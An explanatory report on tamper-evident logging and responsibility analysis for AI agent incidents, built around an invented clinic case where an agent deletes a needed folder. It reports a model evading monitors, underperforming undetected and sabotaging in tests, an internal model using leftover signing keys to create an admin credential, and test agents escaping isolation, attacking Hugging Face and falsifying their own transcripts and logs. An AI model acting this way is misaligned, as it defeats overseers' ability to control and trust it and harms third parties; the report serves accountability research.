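| Checked | 11:05:00 | Outside engineer | Booking program's settings name /data/vol7. On a test server, the program starts with the folder present and gives the same error without it. Finding: the deletion caused the failure. Not established: whether a backup exists |

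The lines marked "Done" come from the tool program, not from the agent. An outside engineer does the check because the technician gave the original instruction and has an interest in the answer.

The entry also separates what the server had recorded from what the agent knew. Something had opened the folder at 07:52, a sign that a program still used it, but the agent received only names and sizes. A log that merged these two lines would wrongly suggest that the agent saw the access time and ignored it.

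### Why a claim must not replace an observation

If the agent had blamed a network fault and the software had then changed the 10:30 line to "Bookings unavailable because of network fault", the record would have lost the words "/data/vol7 not found", which were the best evidence that the agent was wrong. An observation can count for or against several explanations, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and a self-attribution is only one of those explanations.

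The Cruise software's classification of the collision as a "side impact" was also a claim. If the vehicle had stored only that classification instead of its sensor data, investigators might have accepted it and never found the error.

High confidence doesn't justify overwriting an earlier claim. The agent itself wrote the 80% in the sample entry, and nobody knows how reliable that number is until people compare many such claims with outside checks. If the agent gives 100 claims a confidence of 80% and checks support only 55 of them, the operator knows to trust its claims less. That comparison requires the original claims and their confidence numbers, so if the agent changes its mind at 10:40, the log should add a second claim and keep the first.

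The engineer's finding should also have its own line, because engineers make mistakes too. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail can verify the order of events but not that one caused another. The log proves that the deletion came before the failure, but the test with and without the folder was needed to show that the deletion could produce that failure.

### Recording the reason

The sample entry does not include the reason the agent chose that folder. For a robot with explicit rules, the reason can be the rule it applied, which its software can log. For example, a rule might make the robot turn left whenever its right-hand sensor detects an obstacle. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* claims that a log of this kind would show exactly why a robot made a wrong decision, which is plausible if the logged rules produced that decision.

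A language model has no comparable list of rules to log, and its activations are hard to interpret. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or use a tool. But this text is also model output, and it may leave out what determined the action.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Suppose the agent had written at 10:00:27, "vol7 has not been used recently, so it is safe to delete." The sample entry shows that the agent had received no dates of use, so it would have made up this claim. An investigator who saw only the command might never have found that error. An explanation the agent gave at 10:31 might be an excuse for the failed bookings, but the text from 10:00:27 could not be, because nobody knew then that the bookings would fail.

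A model's recorded reasoning cannot prove its motive. In Lindsey's experiments with planted words, a model made up a reason for a word it had never chosen. A model might also have learned to write reasoning that looks acceptable to its monitors. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

### GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning

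OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

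OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, if the flagging relies on a model's reasoning, a model could also receive fewer flags because it writes down less incriminating information.

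The change makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that an agent caused some damage knowingly at 10%. Suppose also that an agent acting knowingly reveals this in its reasoning 90% of the time, and that an innocent agent never appears to. If the investigator reads the reasoning and finds no such sign, the chance falls to about 1%. If an agent acting knowingly revealed this only 40% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 6%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for accidents like the clinic's.

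Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more processing before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer see models' reasoning steps at all. Their concern was not that the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

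### Testing an explanation

An investigator can test an explanation by changing one thing and running the agent again. For example, the investigator can rename the clinic's folder "clinic-bookings" on a copy of the server. If the agent deleted the original folder because it did not know what was inside, it should usually leave the renamed one alone. If it still deletes the folder in 18 of 20 runs, ignorance is a poor explanation, whatever the agent wrote at the time. Several runs are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input.

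This test requires the exact model version, settings, instructions and inputs, which is another reason to record them all. The test may become impossible if the developer withdraws that version, and its results may be misleading if the agent recognises the copy as a test.

Designers disagree about whether to log written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder, while Google recommends logging it where feasible. Leaving it out keeps readers from mistaking it for a true account, but also loses leads such as the invented claim about the folder's last use. A reasonable compromise is to store the reasoning in a separate file, linked to entry 417 and labelled as the agent's own output. If the developer supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the label should say so, because the summary may omit important details.

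## How a record is protected against alteration

Anyone who can change the record of the clinic's accident could replace "/data/vol7" with the name of a harmless folder, and investigators would then look for the cause somewhere else. Four parties might have a reason to change a record like this one:

| Party | Possible reason | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | To free disk space or hide a mistake | Any file its tools can change, perhaps including the log |
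| Intruder | To hide a break-in | Possibly everything on the server, from the moment of the break-in |
| Operator | To avoid blame | The whole server from the first day, including the recorder's settings and the backups |
| Developer | To hide a defect | The agent's software and updates, and any records on the developer's own computers |

The server's permissions can keep the agent out of the log, but not the IT company, which sets them. The company is also harder to guard against than an intruder because it controlled the server before the recorder wrote its first entry.

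A tamper-resistant record needs storage that is hard to rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give recordable CDs and paper printouts as examples. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer so that an attacker could not erase its log. Cryptography alone cannot stop anyone from deleting entries, but it can make the record tamper-evident, so that a check can reveal changes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody ever examines the log.

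### Hash chains

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash from any amount of data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash stored beside each entry would reveal a careless change, but an attacker could replace the hash along with the entry. A *hash chain* makes this harder by calculating each hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

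hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash method. Suppose an attacker changes the folder name in the second of four entries. The table uses fictional four-character hashes:

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technician: "Free up disk space" | 7b2e | 7b2e |
| 2. Delete /data/vol7 (changed to /data/vol9) | c914 | 05da |
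| 3. Delete tool: success | 3fa8 | 61b7 |
| 4. Delete /data/vol3 | e05c | 9d32 |

A checker that recalculates the chain from the start gets 05da at entry 2, but the log has c914. If the attacker replaces c914 with 05da, entry 2 matches, but entry 3 now gives 61b7 instead of 3fa8. Replacing that hash moves the mismatch to entry 4. Once the attacker has replaced all three hashes, the chain is consistent and nothing in the log reveals the change. But if the clinic has a copy of the original last hash, e05c, it can detect the change because the new last hash is 9d32.

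An attacker can also cut entries off the end without recalculating anything. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genomes, notes that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log cut off after entry 2 therefore looks like one that only ever had two entries. The outside copy should include the number of entries as well as the last hash.

### Keys that change

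A recorder can make recalculation harder by including a secret key in the calculation, so that only someone with the key can produce valid codes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a keyed chain to log an agent's halts. Its software detected tampering in all 500 trials, which included changing, removing and swapping entries and forging their codes. But the removed entry always came from the middle of a ten-entry log, so the trials did not test cutting off the end. The trials also covered only attackers without the key. The recorder needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the server may well find it there.

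In 1997, Bellare and Yee defined a property called *forward integrity*, which means that an attacker who takes over a machine cannot alter its earlier log entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey achieve this by changing the key after every entry:

1. Before logging starts, the recorder shares its first key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the recorder uses the current key to calculate a code that covers the chain so far.
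3. It then calculates the next key by hashing the current one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the current one.
4. To check the log, the trusted computer works out every key from A₀ and recalculates the codes.

An intruder who breaks into the clinic's server after entry 430 finds only the key for entry 431. To forge entry 417, the intruder would need its key, and there is no practical way to recover that key by reversing the hashes. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write valid replacements, so the trusted computer will find the gap. When a log is complete, the recorder writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so nobody can later cut the log short and close it at an earlier point.

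Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, because the intruder then controls what the recorder writes. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would mislead investigators about when the break-in happened. They also say a machine with a constant, reliable connection doesn't need this method, because it can send each entry to the trusted computer immediately. Changing keys are more useful for a machine that is often offline, such as a delivery robot.

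The method does not protect against an operator who copies A₀ before the recorder erases it. With that key, the IT company could rewrite the whole log and calculate valid codes for every entry. The trusted computer also has A₀, so it could forge entries too. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating a log from verifying it, so the public can check a log without the keys needed to write it.

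### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient when an outsider needs to check a single entry. The clinic might want to show its insurer the deletion of vol7 without disclosing the whole log, whose file names include patients' names. To check that entry against the last hash in the chain, the insurer would also need data on every later entry.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries, the steps are:

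1. Hash each entry to get a, b, c and d.
2. Hash a and b together to get p, and hash c and d together to get q.
3. Hash p and q together to get the *root*.

The root depends on every entry, like the last hash in a chain. But to prove that entry 2 is in the log, the clinic only has to supply that entry and the hashes a and q, so the insurer doesn't need to read any other entry. The insurer hashes the entry to get b, combines b with a to get p, and combines p with q to get the root. If the result matches a root that the insurer already has, the entry was in the log when someone calculated that root.

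Each time the log doubles in length, the proof needs one more hash. Four entries need 2 hashes, eight need 3, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries need 20. With 32-byte hashes, a proof for one entry in that last log takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Real proofs can be somewhat larger. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a 3 KB proof, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than the clinic's agent would produce.

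A Merkle tree can also prove that new entries were added to a log without changing the old ones. Suppose the clinic receives a root covering 416 entries at 10:00 and another covering 430 entries at 10:31. The IT company can send a small set of hashes from which the clinic can calculate both roots, which proves that the first 416 entries are the same in both versions. If the company had changed entry 200 between those times, it could not produce such a set.

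But the company could keep two versions of the log and show one to the clinic and the other to the insurer, a deception known as a *fork*. Each version would pass every check, and the clinic and the insurer would discover the fork only if they compared roots.

### Publishing the root

Someone outside the operator's control must hold the root so that the operator can't rewrite the log unnoticed. This is called *anchoring*. The IT company could email the root to the clinic every hour. The email would contain no readable patient information, and the clinic would have no reason to help the company rewrite the log.

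*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions from a separate computer, says that only an outside anchor can reveal a complete rewrite by someone with full control of the log. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs an append-only log, which lets users add entries but not change them.

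Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements:

| Arrangement | What a checker must trust | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | The operator |
| Signed root | The signing key | Anyone with the matching public key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Anyone with a proof |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Anyone with its certificate |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Anyone with the entry and a proof |

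A *transparency log* is a public, append-only log that outsiders can check. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. It now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). A *timestamping authority* signs a hash together with the time. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uses such timestamps to seal the records of agent runs. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain, so no single party can easily rewrite it.

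Schneier and Kelsey suggest another arrangement, in which several machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If the clinic's server did this with servers at other clinics, anyone who rewrote one log would also have to alter the others to hide the change. The protection would be weak if the same IT company ran all the servers.

Most disputes probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is useful when they haven't agreed on anyone to trust. The clinic and the IT company already have a contract, which could name a third party to hold the roots.

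### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain. A program intercepts each tool call and adds it to the chain. After a set number of events, by default 100, it closes the batch, called an *epoch*, and calculates a Merkle root, Mₜ. It then combines this with the result from the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

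The program writes Rₜ to the blockchain. If someone later deletes a whole epoch, the R after the gap will not match the R before it. The events stay off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each one with a separate key. An operator can then disclose three events out of a thousand without giving access to the others.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on artificial sequences of up to 10,000 events. Recording a typical event took about 48 microseconds. About one event in 100 took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing an epoch and preparing its entry for the blockchain. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. These delays and storage needs are negligible for most agents, and a million events would need only about half a gigabyte.

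The cost of anchoring depends on how often the recorder writes to the blockchain. The table gives the projected fees for 100,000 events on Ethereum and on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there:

| Events per epoch | Time between roots at one event per second | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
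| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network, then assumed prices for that work, so actual fees could be very different.

Events that the recorder has not yet anchored are easier to rewrite. The clinic's agent made 14 deletions in about half an hour, and at that rate an epoch of 100 events would take more than three hours to fill. Someone could rewrite the log after the bookings failed but before the recorder anchored the deletion. The recorder should also close an epoch after a fixed time, such as a minute.

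To test tamper detection, the researchers made changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows how many the software detected:

| Change | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Create a fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

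The chain alone did not detect changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees made these changes detectable, because the recorder had already calculated a root that covered the last event. Only anchoring revealed forks. These results follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

The tests could not show how an operator would use the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might delay anchoring roots to the blockchain, so someone would have to watch for late ones. An operator could also lose the stored events. The blockchain would still prove that a log had existed, but nobody could recover its contents.

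Privacy rules may require an operator to erase some of a record's contents. *aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from hashes of the contents, so the operator can erase a patient's details and the remaining chain still passes its checks.

### Hardware that attests which program wrote the log

An anchored log does not show which software wrote it. The developer could release an update that logs less, or the operator could run a cheaper model than the one it promised, and the log would still pass every check.

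In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Even if the crew is honest and careful, readers have only its word for what happened. Similarly, every statement in an agent's log comes from the software whose behaviour is in question. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov argues that an agent's log also needs evidence from something the operator cannot rewrite.

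That evidence comes from *remote attestation*, in which a computer proves to an outside checker what software it is running. Sokolov uses a security chip called a *Trusted Platform Module*. It works as follows:

1. As the computer starts, it measures each piece of software it loads and adds the result to a register in the chip.
2. An outside checker sends the computer a new random number.
3. The chip signs the register values together with a hash of the log entry's outcome and the random number.
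4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the register values with those of the approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old reply, and the hash ties the reply to a particular outcome. Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved software and a new random number | Accepted |
| A different measurement for the model | Software did not match |
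| An old reply to a new random number | Out of date |
| A forged outcome with a genuine reply | Rejected |

The test used a software imitation of the chip, an invented log and a placeholder for the measurement of a real model. It therefore shows that the procedure can work, but not that a real machine would resist an attack. Sokolov also acknowledges that attestation only moves trust to the hardware manufacturer. If the clinic's agent used a model on the developer's computers, those computers would need attestation too.

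Sokolov's analogy is persuasive about who controls the recorder, but a flight recorder also receives data directly from the aircraft's instruments, while an attested logging program at the clinic would still copy the word "success" from the delete tool. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, notes that secure hardware runs whatever code it receives. If a mistake in the approved program makes it write a wrong entry, the hardware will still correctly attest that the approved program wrote it.

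### What none of this proves

Even with all these protections, the recorder may write a false entry. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to the log kept by its *harness*, the software that runs an agent's tool calls, and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

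The log may also be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check of the agent's own log can rule this out. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails on Monday and logs both. On Tuesday it does the same, but also sends an unapproved email that it doesn't log. If the details of the logged emails match, the two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the logs must give the same result for both days. Signatures don't help, because they cover only the entries that exist.

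Gaps can appear in a record without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time, so when the model sent several, it rejected them all and logged neither the request nor the rejection, which left a log that looked complete.

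Careful readers often miss alterations in a log, so reading is a poor substitute for comparing the log with a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

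Finally, a system may act through channels that the recorder doesn't cover. The clinic's agent could write a script that deletes old folders every night. The recorder would log the creation of the script but not the deletions, since they involve no tool call. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but not that it records every event.

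### Recording at the tool's end

The most useful remedy is a second log that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues recorded, from outside the harness, the messages it exchanged with the model and the programs it ran. They then compared the two logs to find events missing from the harness's log and events that appeared only there, which were probably invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

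Few operators could protect a record this way with their existing software. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The researchers controlled the outside log in their experiments, but an operator that controlled both that log and its own could change both.

Zhao therefore recommends naming a second system to record every important type of action, such as a mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through. In an invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway's record lists four. The agent's log passes its integrity check, so the discrepancy appears only when the two records are compared. The agent still may not have sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account, so the gateway would also have to record which program sent each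 message.

At the clinic, the storage system could log every deletion and the program that requested it, including deletions by the nightly script. It would be better for a separate hosting company to keep this second log than the IT company, which has an interest in the outcome. The log needs only the folder name, the time and the program's identity, not copies of patients' files.

Numbered *heartbeats*, which the recorder writes as entries at fixed intervals even if nothing else has happened, help to detect when it has stopped or lost entries. Every minute, the recorder could send the clinic a heartbeat number, the total number of entries and the latest hash. If heartbeat 1,204 never arrives, the recorder may have stopped, the connection may have failed, or someone may have interfered. The clinic can ask about it immediately instead of discovering a gap weeks later. Anyone who wants to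 rewrite the log unnoticed must do so before the next heartbeat leaves the server. But heartbeats continue normally if a running recorder fails to log a deletion, so the clinic still needs the storage log.

The IT company can deal with unrecorded channels by restricting what the agent can reach. It could keep the server's passwords in a gateway that logs every command, so that the agent can only act on the server through the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using attestation to show outsiders that such a gateway is running the approved program, but they have not built this. The gateway would also have to block the agent from creating scheduled scripts, or log the commands in those scripts as they run.

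## How investigators assign responsibility from a record

Even if the clinic's storage system and gateway recorded every command and nobody altered the record, investigators would still have to work out which commands made the bookings fail and who should have acted differently. In the record, the deletion at 10:00 looks just like the 13 that followed it, and a longer job could leave thousands of such entries.

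### Finding the decisive step

The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests whether a language model can work out from a log which agent caused a failure and at which step. It contains 184 logs of failed jobs in which several language-model agents worked together. Each log is labeled with the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive error. According to *AUDITA*, a preprint by Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

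Du and Chen later ran the benchmark again with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024:

| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 41% | 26% |
| Step by step | 51% | 30% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 42% | 34% |

Results for steps are about twice as good as before but still wrong about two times in three. Newer models may do better.

Some of the errors may come from the labels, which allow only one culprit. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others stayed silent during the decisive error but was not labeled as responsible. In the clinic's accident, the deletion, the vague instruction and the missing confirmation step all contributed, so a method that had to name only one would likewise leave out the other two.

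### How Audita works

Du and Chen's own software, Audita, can assign responsibility to several parties at once. It works in six steps:

1. Every participant, human or machine, signs its messages. Each message cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the change it is meant to produce. A recorder seals the messages in a Merkle tree.
2. After an incident, the operator defines the bad outcome as a condition, such as "the booking program cannot load its data". Audita collects the verified messages that connect to this outcome through citations. It also adds any required action that nobody took.
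3. It checks whether the change each command was meant to produce happened and contributed to the outcome. Commands that fail this check drop out.
4. It grades the remaining messages using Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause.
5. It runs the events again without the suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.
6. It compares each participant's conduct with duties that the operator registered in advance.

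The grade in step 4 is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the smallest set whose removal prevents the outcome, and |W| is the number of other messages the software must hold fixed. This gives the same values as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A participant's score is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.

### The two folders at the clinic

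In the overdetermined version of the clinic's accident, two agents each delete a folder that the booking program needs. Both commands pass step 3, because either deletion alone would stop the program. Preventing the failure requires removing both deletions, so |X| is 2, |W| is 0 and each agent scores 1/2. In step 5, investigators rerun the morning without either deletion to confirm that the bookings load.

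If one instruction from the technician started both agents, removing that message would also have prevented the failure. By the same formula, the technician scores 1, twice as much as either agent that deleted something. The scores measure how much the outcome depended on each participant, so someone who gave an ordinary instruction can score highly. They are not shares of the blame, and here they add up to 2.

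The duties in step 6 distinguish causing a failure from being at fault for it. Suppose the IT company has registered a duty to search the server's settings for a folder's name before deleting it. The first agent skipped the search, while the second searched and found nothing. Audita would report that both agents caused the failure but only the first broke a duty. It would find no breach by the technician unless the company also had a rule about naming folders.

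In the preemption case, the second agent tries to delete a folder that is already gone. If its message stated only that the folder would be absent, the command would seem to have worked. The message therefore has to state a change from present to absent. No such change happened when the second agent ran its command, so investigators rule out the command at step 3.

### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen measured how far the responsibility each method assigned was from the correct values. If the correct value is 1/2 for each of two agents and a method assigns 0 to both, its error is 1.

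The first test used a team of language models that solved school maths problems. One model planned, three solved each problem separately, one combined their answers and one checked the result. The researchers deliberately introduced faults. The second test, called CulpaBench, used simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. Du and Chen built it themselves, modelling the accidents on 42 public records of real ones.

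| Method | Error on maths problems | Error on robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

Removing one message at a time is the but-for test, which cleared both parties in the overdetermined accidents, as it does at the clinic. *Shapley values* instead divide an outcome among participants by averaging what each one adds across different combinations of participants. When a much smaller model solved the maths problems, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

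Audita's perfect score on robot accidents mainly shows that the software applies its theory of responsibility correctly, because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same theory. It does not show that a court or an experienced accident investigator would agree with those answers. The maths test has a similar bias. In 138 of its 145 failures, the correct answer was that both a solver and the model that combined the answers were responsible, so a judge that names only one culprit could not score well.

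A test with 300 accidents that were nobody's fault depends less on the details of the theory. Audita blamed no one, but the language models blamed someone every time, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. A company that just asks a chatbot who caused an accident can therefore expect it to name someone, even when no one was at fault.

The verdict also depends on which duties apply. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but not the facts, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. At the clinic, the IT company would probably write the duties for its own agents. If it registered no duty to check a folder before deleting it, neither agent could be in breach.

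A malicious participant can also make an innocent one look heavily involved in a failure. Suppose a malicious agent deletes the bookings only if the maintenance agent sends its usual disk report, and cites that report as its reason. The report is then a cause of the failure. In 600 simulated attacks like this, the innocent participant always received the maximum score for involvement, but Audita never classed it as culpable because it had broken no duty. The innocent participant is protected only if people read the verdict as well as the score.

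### Audita's three assumptions

Audita assumes that investigators can repeat the events exactly, that participants influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory.

Du and Chen had to run one request at a time on an otherwise idle server to repeat events exactly, because processing several together changes the rounding in the calculations. The clinic's agent probably uses a model on its developer's computers, where thousands of customers share the hardware. If so, Audita has to repeat the run many times and report a probability. It also reports how closely each repetition followed the recorded actions, since an agent that does not delete the folder at 10:00 might delete it at 10:05.

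Audita loses much of its advantage when it cannot rerun a log. The logs in Who&When cannot be rerun, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version that only read them. It identified the right agent 41% of the time and the right step 32% of the time, no better overall than the language models in the first table.

People and agents in workplaces also break the rule about recorded messages. The technician might telephone a colleague, or one agent might leave a file on the disk called "safe to delete" that another agent later reads. Du and Chen tested this by moving 31% of the communication out of the record. Audita missed some responsibility as a result, but it did not assign responsibility to anyone wrongly in 1,200 trials. If the same holds at the clinic, the investigators could rely more on a finding that someone was responsible than on the absence of one.

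Stolen keys are more dangerous because a thief can use them to sign messages in someone else's name. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to create an administrator credential.

Responsibility for large incidents also takes too long to calculate. The computing time doubles with each additional suspected message. Eight messages take about a second, so the clinic's 14 deletions would take about a minute, and 30 messages would take about seven weeks.

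### Judging intention

An investigator may also want to know whether a machine was trying to cause the outcome. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues argue that manufacturers should plausibly face a higher standard if their machines harm people intentionally than if the harm is negligent or accidental. They use "intention" narrowly, to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards.

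Their method needs a model of the machine's surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. From this, software calculates three probabilities of the harmful event at each moment. P_max is the probability if the machine did everything it could to bring the event about, P_min is the probability if it did everything to avoid it, and P is the probability given how the machine actually behaves. Two quantities follow:

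scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much influence the machine had. The intention quotient runs from 0, if the machine did all it could to avoid the event, to 1, if it did all it could to cause it. Here are three invented cases in which a car hits a pedestrian:

| Case | P_min | P | P_max | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
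| Careful car, dry road | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Aggressive car, dry road | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any car, sheet ice | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The investigator sets thresholds in advance. If these are 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the scope, the first car's behaviour counts as evidence against intention and the second car's as evidence for it. The third case supports no conclusion, because the car could hardly affect what happened. For a longer sequence of events, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the machine had more influence.

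If the result is unclear, the software generates similar scenarios and adds them to the average. An expert might ask what the car would have done if it had been driving more slowly or if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. The software can also vary such details automatically. In a case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared several driving programs in the same scenario and report that the method could distinguish "intentional" collisions from "accidental" ones.

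A high quotient can be misleading if the machine was pursuing some other goal. Suppose the clinic's agent always deletes the largest folders first, and the bookings are in one of them. If it has a 95% chance of deleting the bookings, and the possible range is 0% to 100%, the quotient is 0.95, even though the agent had no information about bookings. Moving the bookings to a small folder might lower the quotient to 0.05, which would show that the agent was choosing folders by size. But the method generates such variations only when the first result is unclear, and 0.95 is above the threshold. Investigators should therefore run them even when the first result seems decisive.

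A car manufacturer may already have a simulator that can supply the probabilities, but a model of the clinic's server would be as hard to build for this method as for a harm detector.

### Mock accidents

Investigators can practise on staged accidents, where the organisers know the true cause. In 2020, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues published a draft framework for investigating accidents with social robots. They planned to test it in mock accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In 2021 the group published a role-play interview about a scenario in which someone had been hurt near a robot. Participants decided what they would do and said what they thought had happened.

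Interviews like these can show what witnesses notice and what they assume. Testing a recorder would also require investigators to work from its data without knowing how the organisers had staged the accident. The organisers could then compare the investigators' conclusion with the true cause, which is rarely possible after a real accident.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated and also invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

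The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to this model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

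The investigators had far more evidence than most accidents leave:

| Evidence | Amount | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files from the main board | Over 70,000 | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Records of the agents' actions and written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Most had small gaps, and none had times for individual actions |
| Interviews with OpenAI researchers | 9 people | They were still investigating the incident themselves |

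OpenAI initially supplied the investigators with about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set, and OpenAI later provided almost 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and found it for 93.

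The investigators did not discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until they had the larger set. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents also tried to edit log files they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism.

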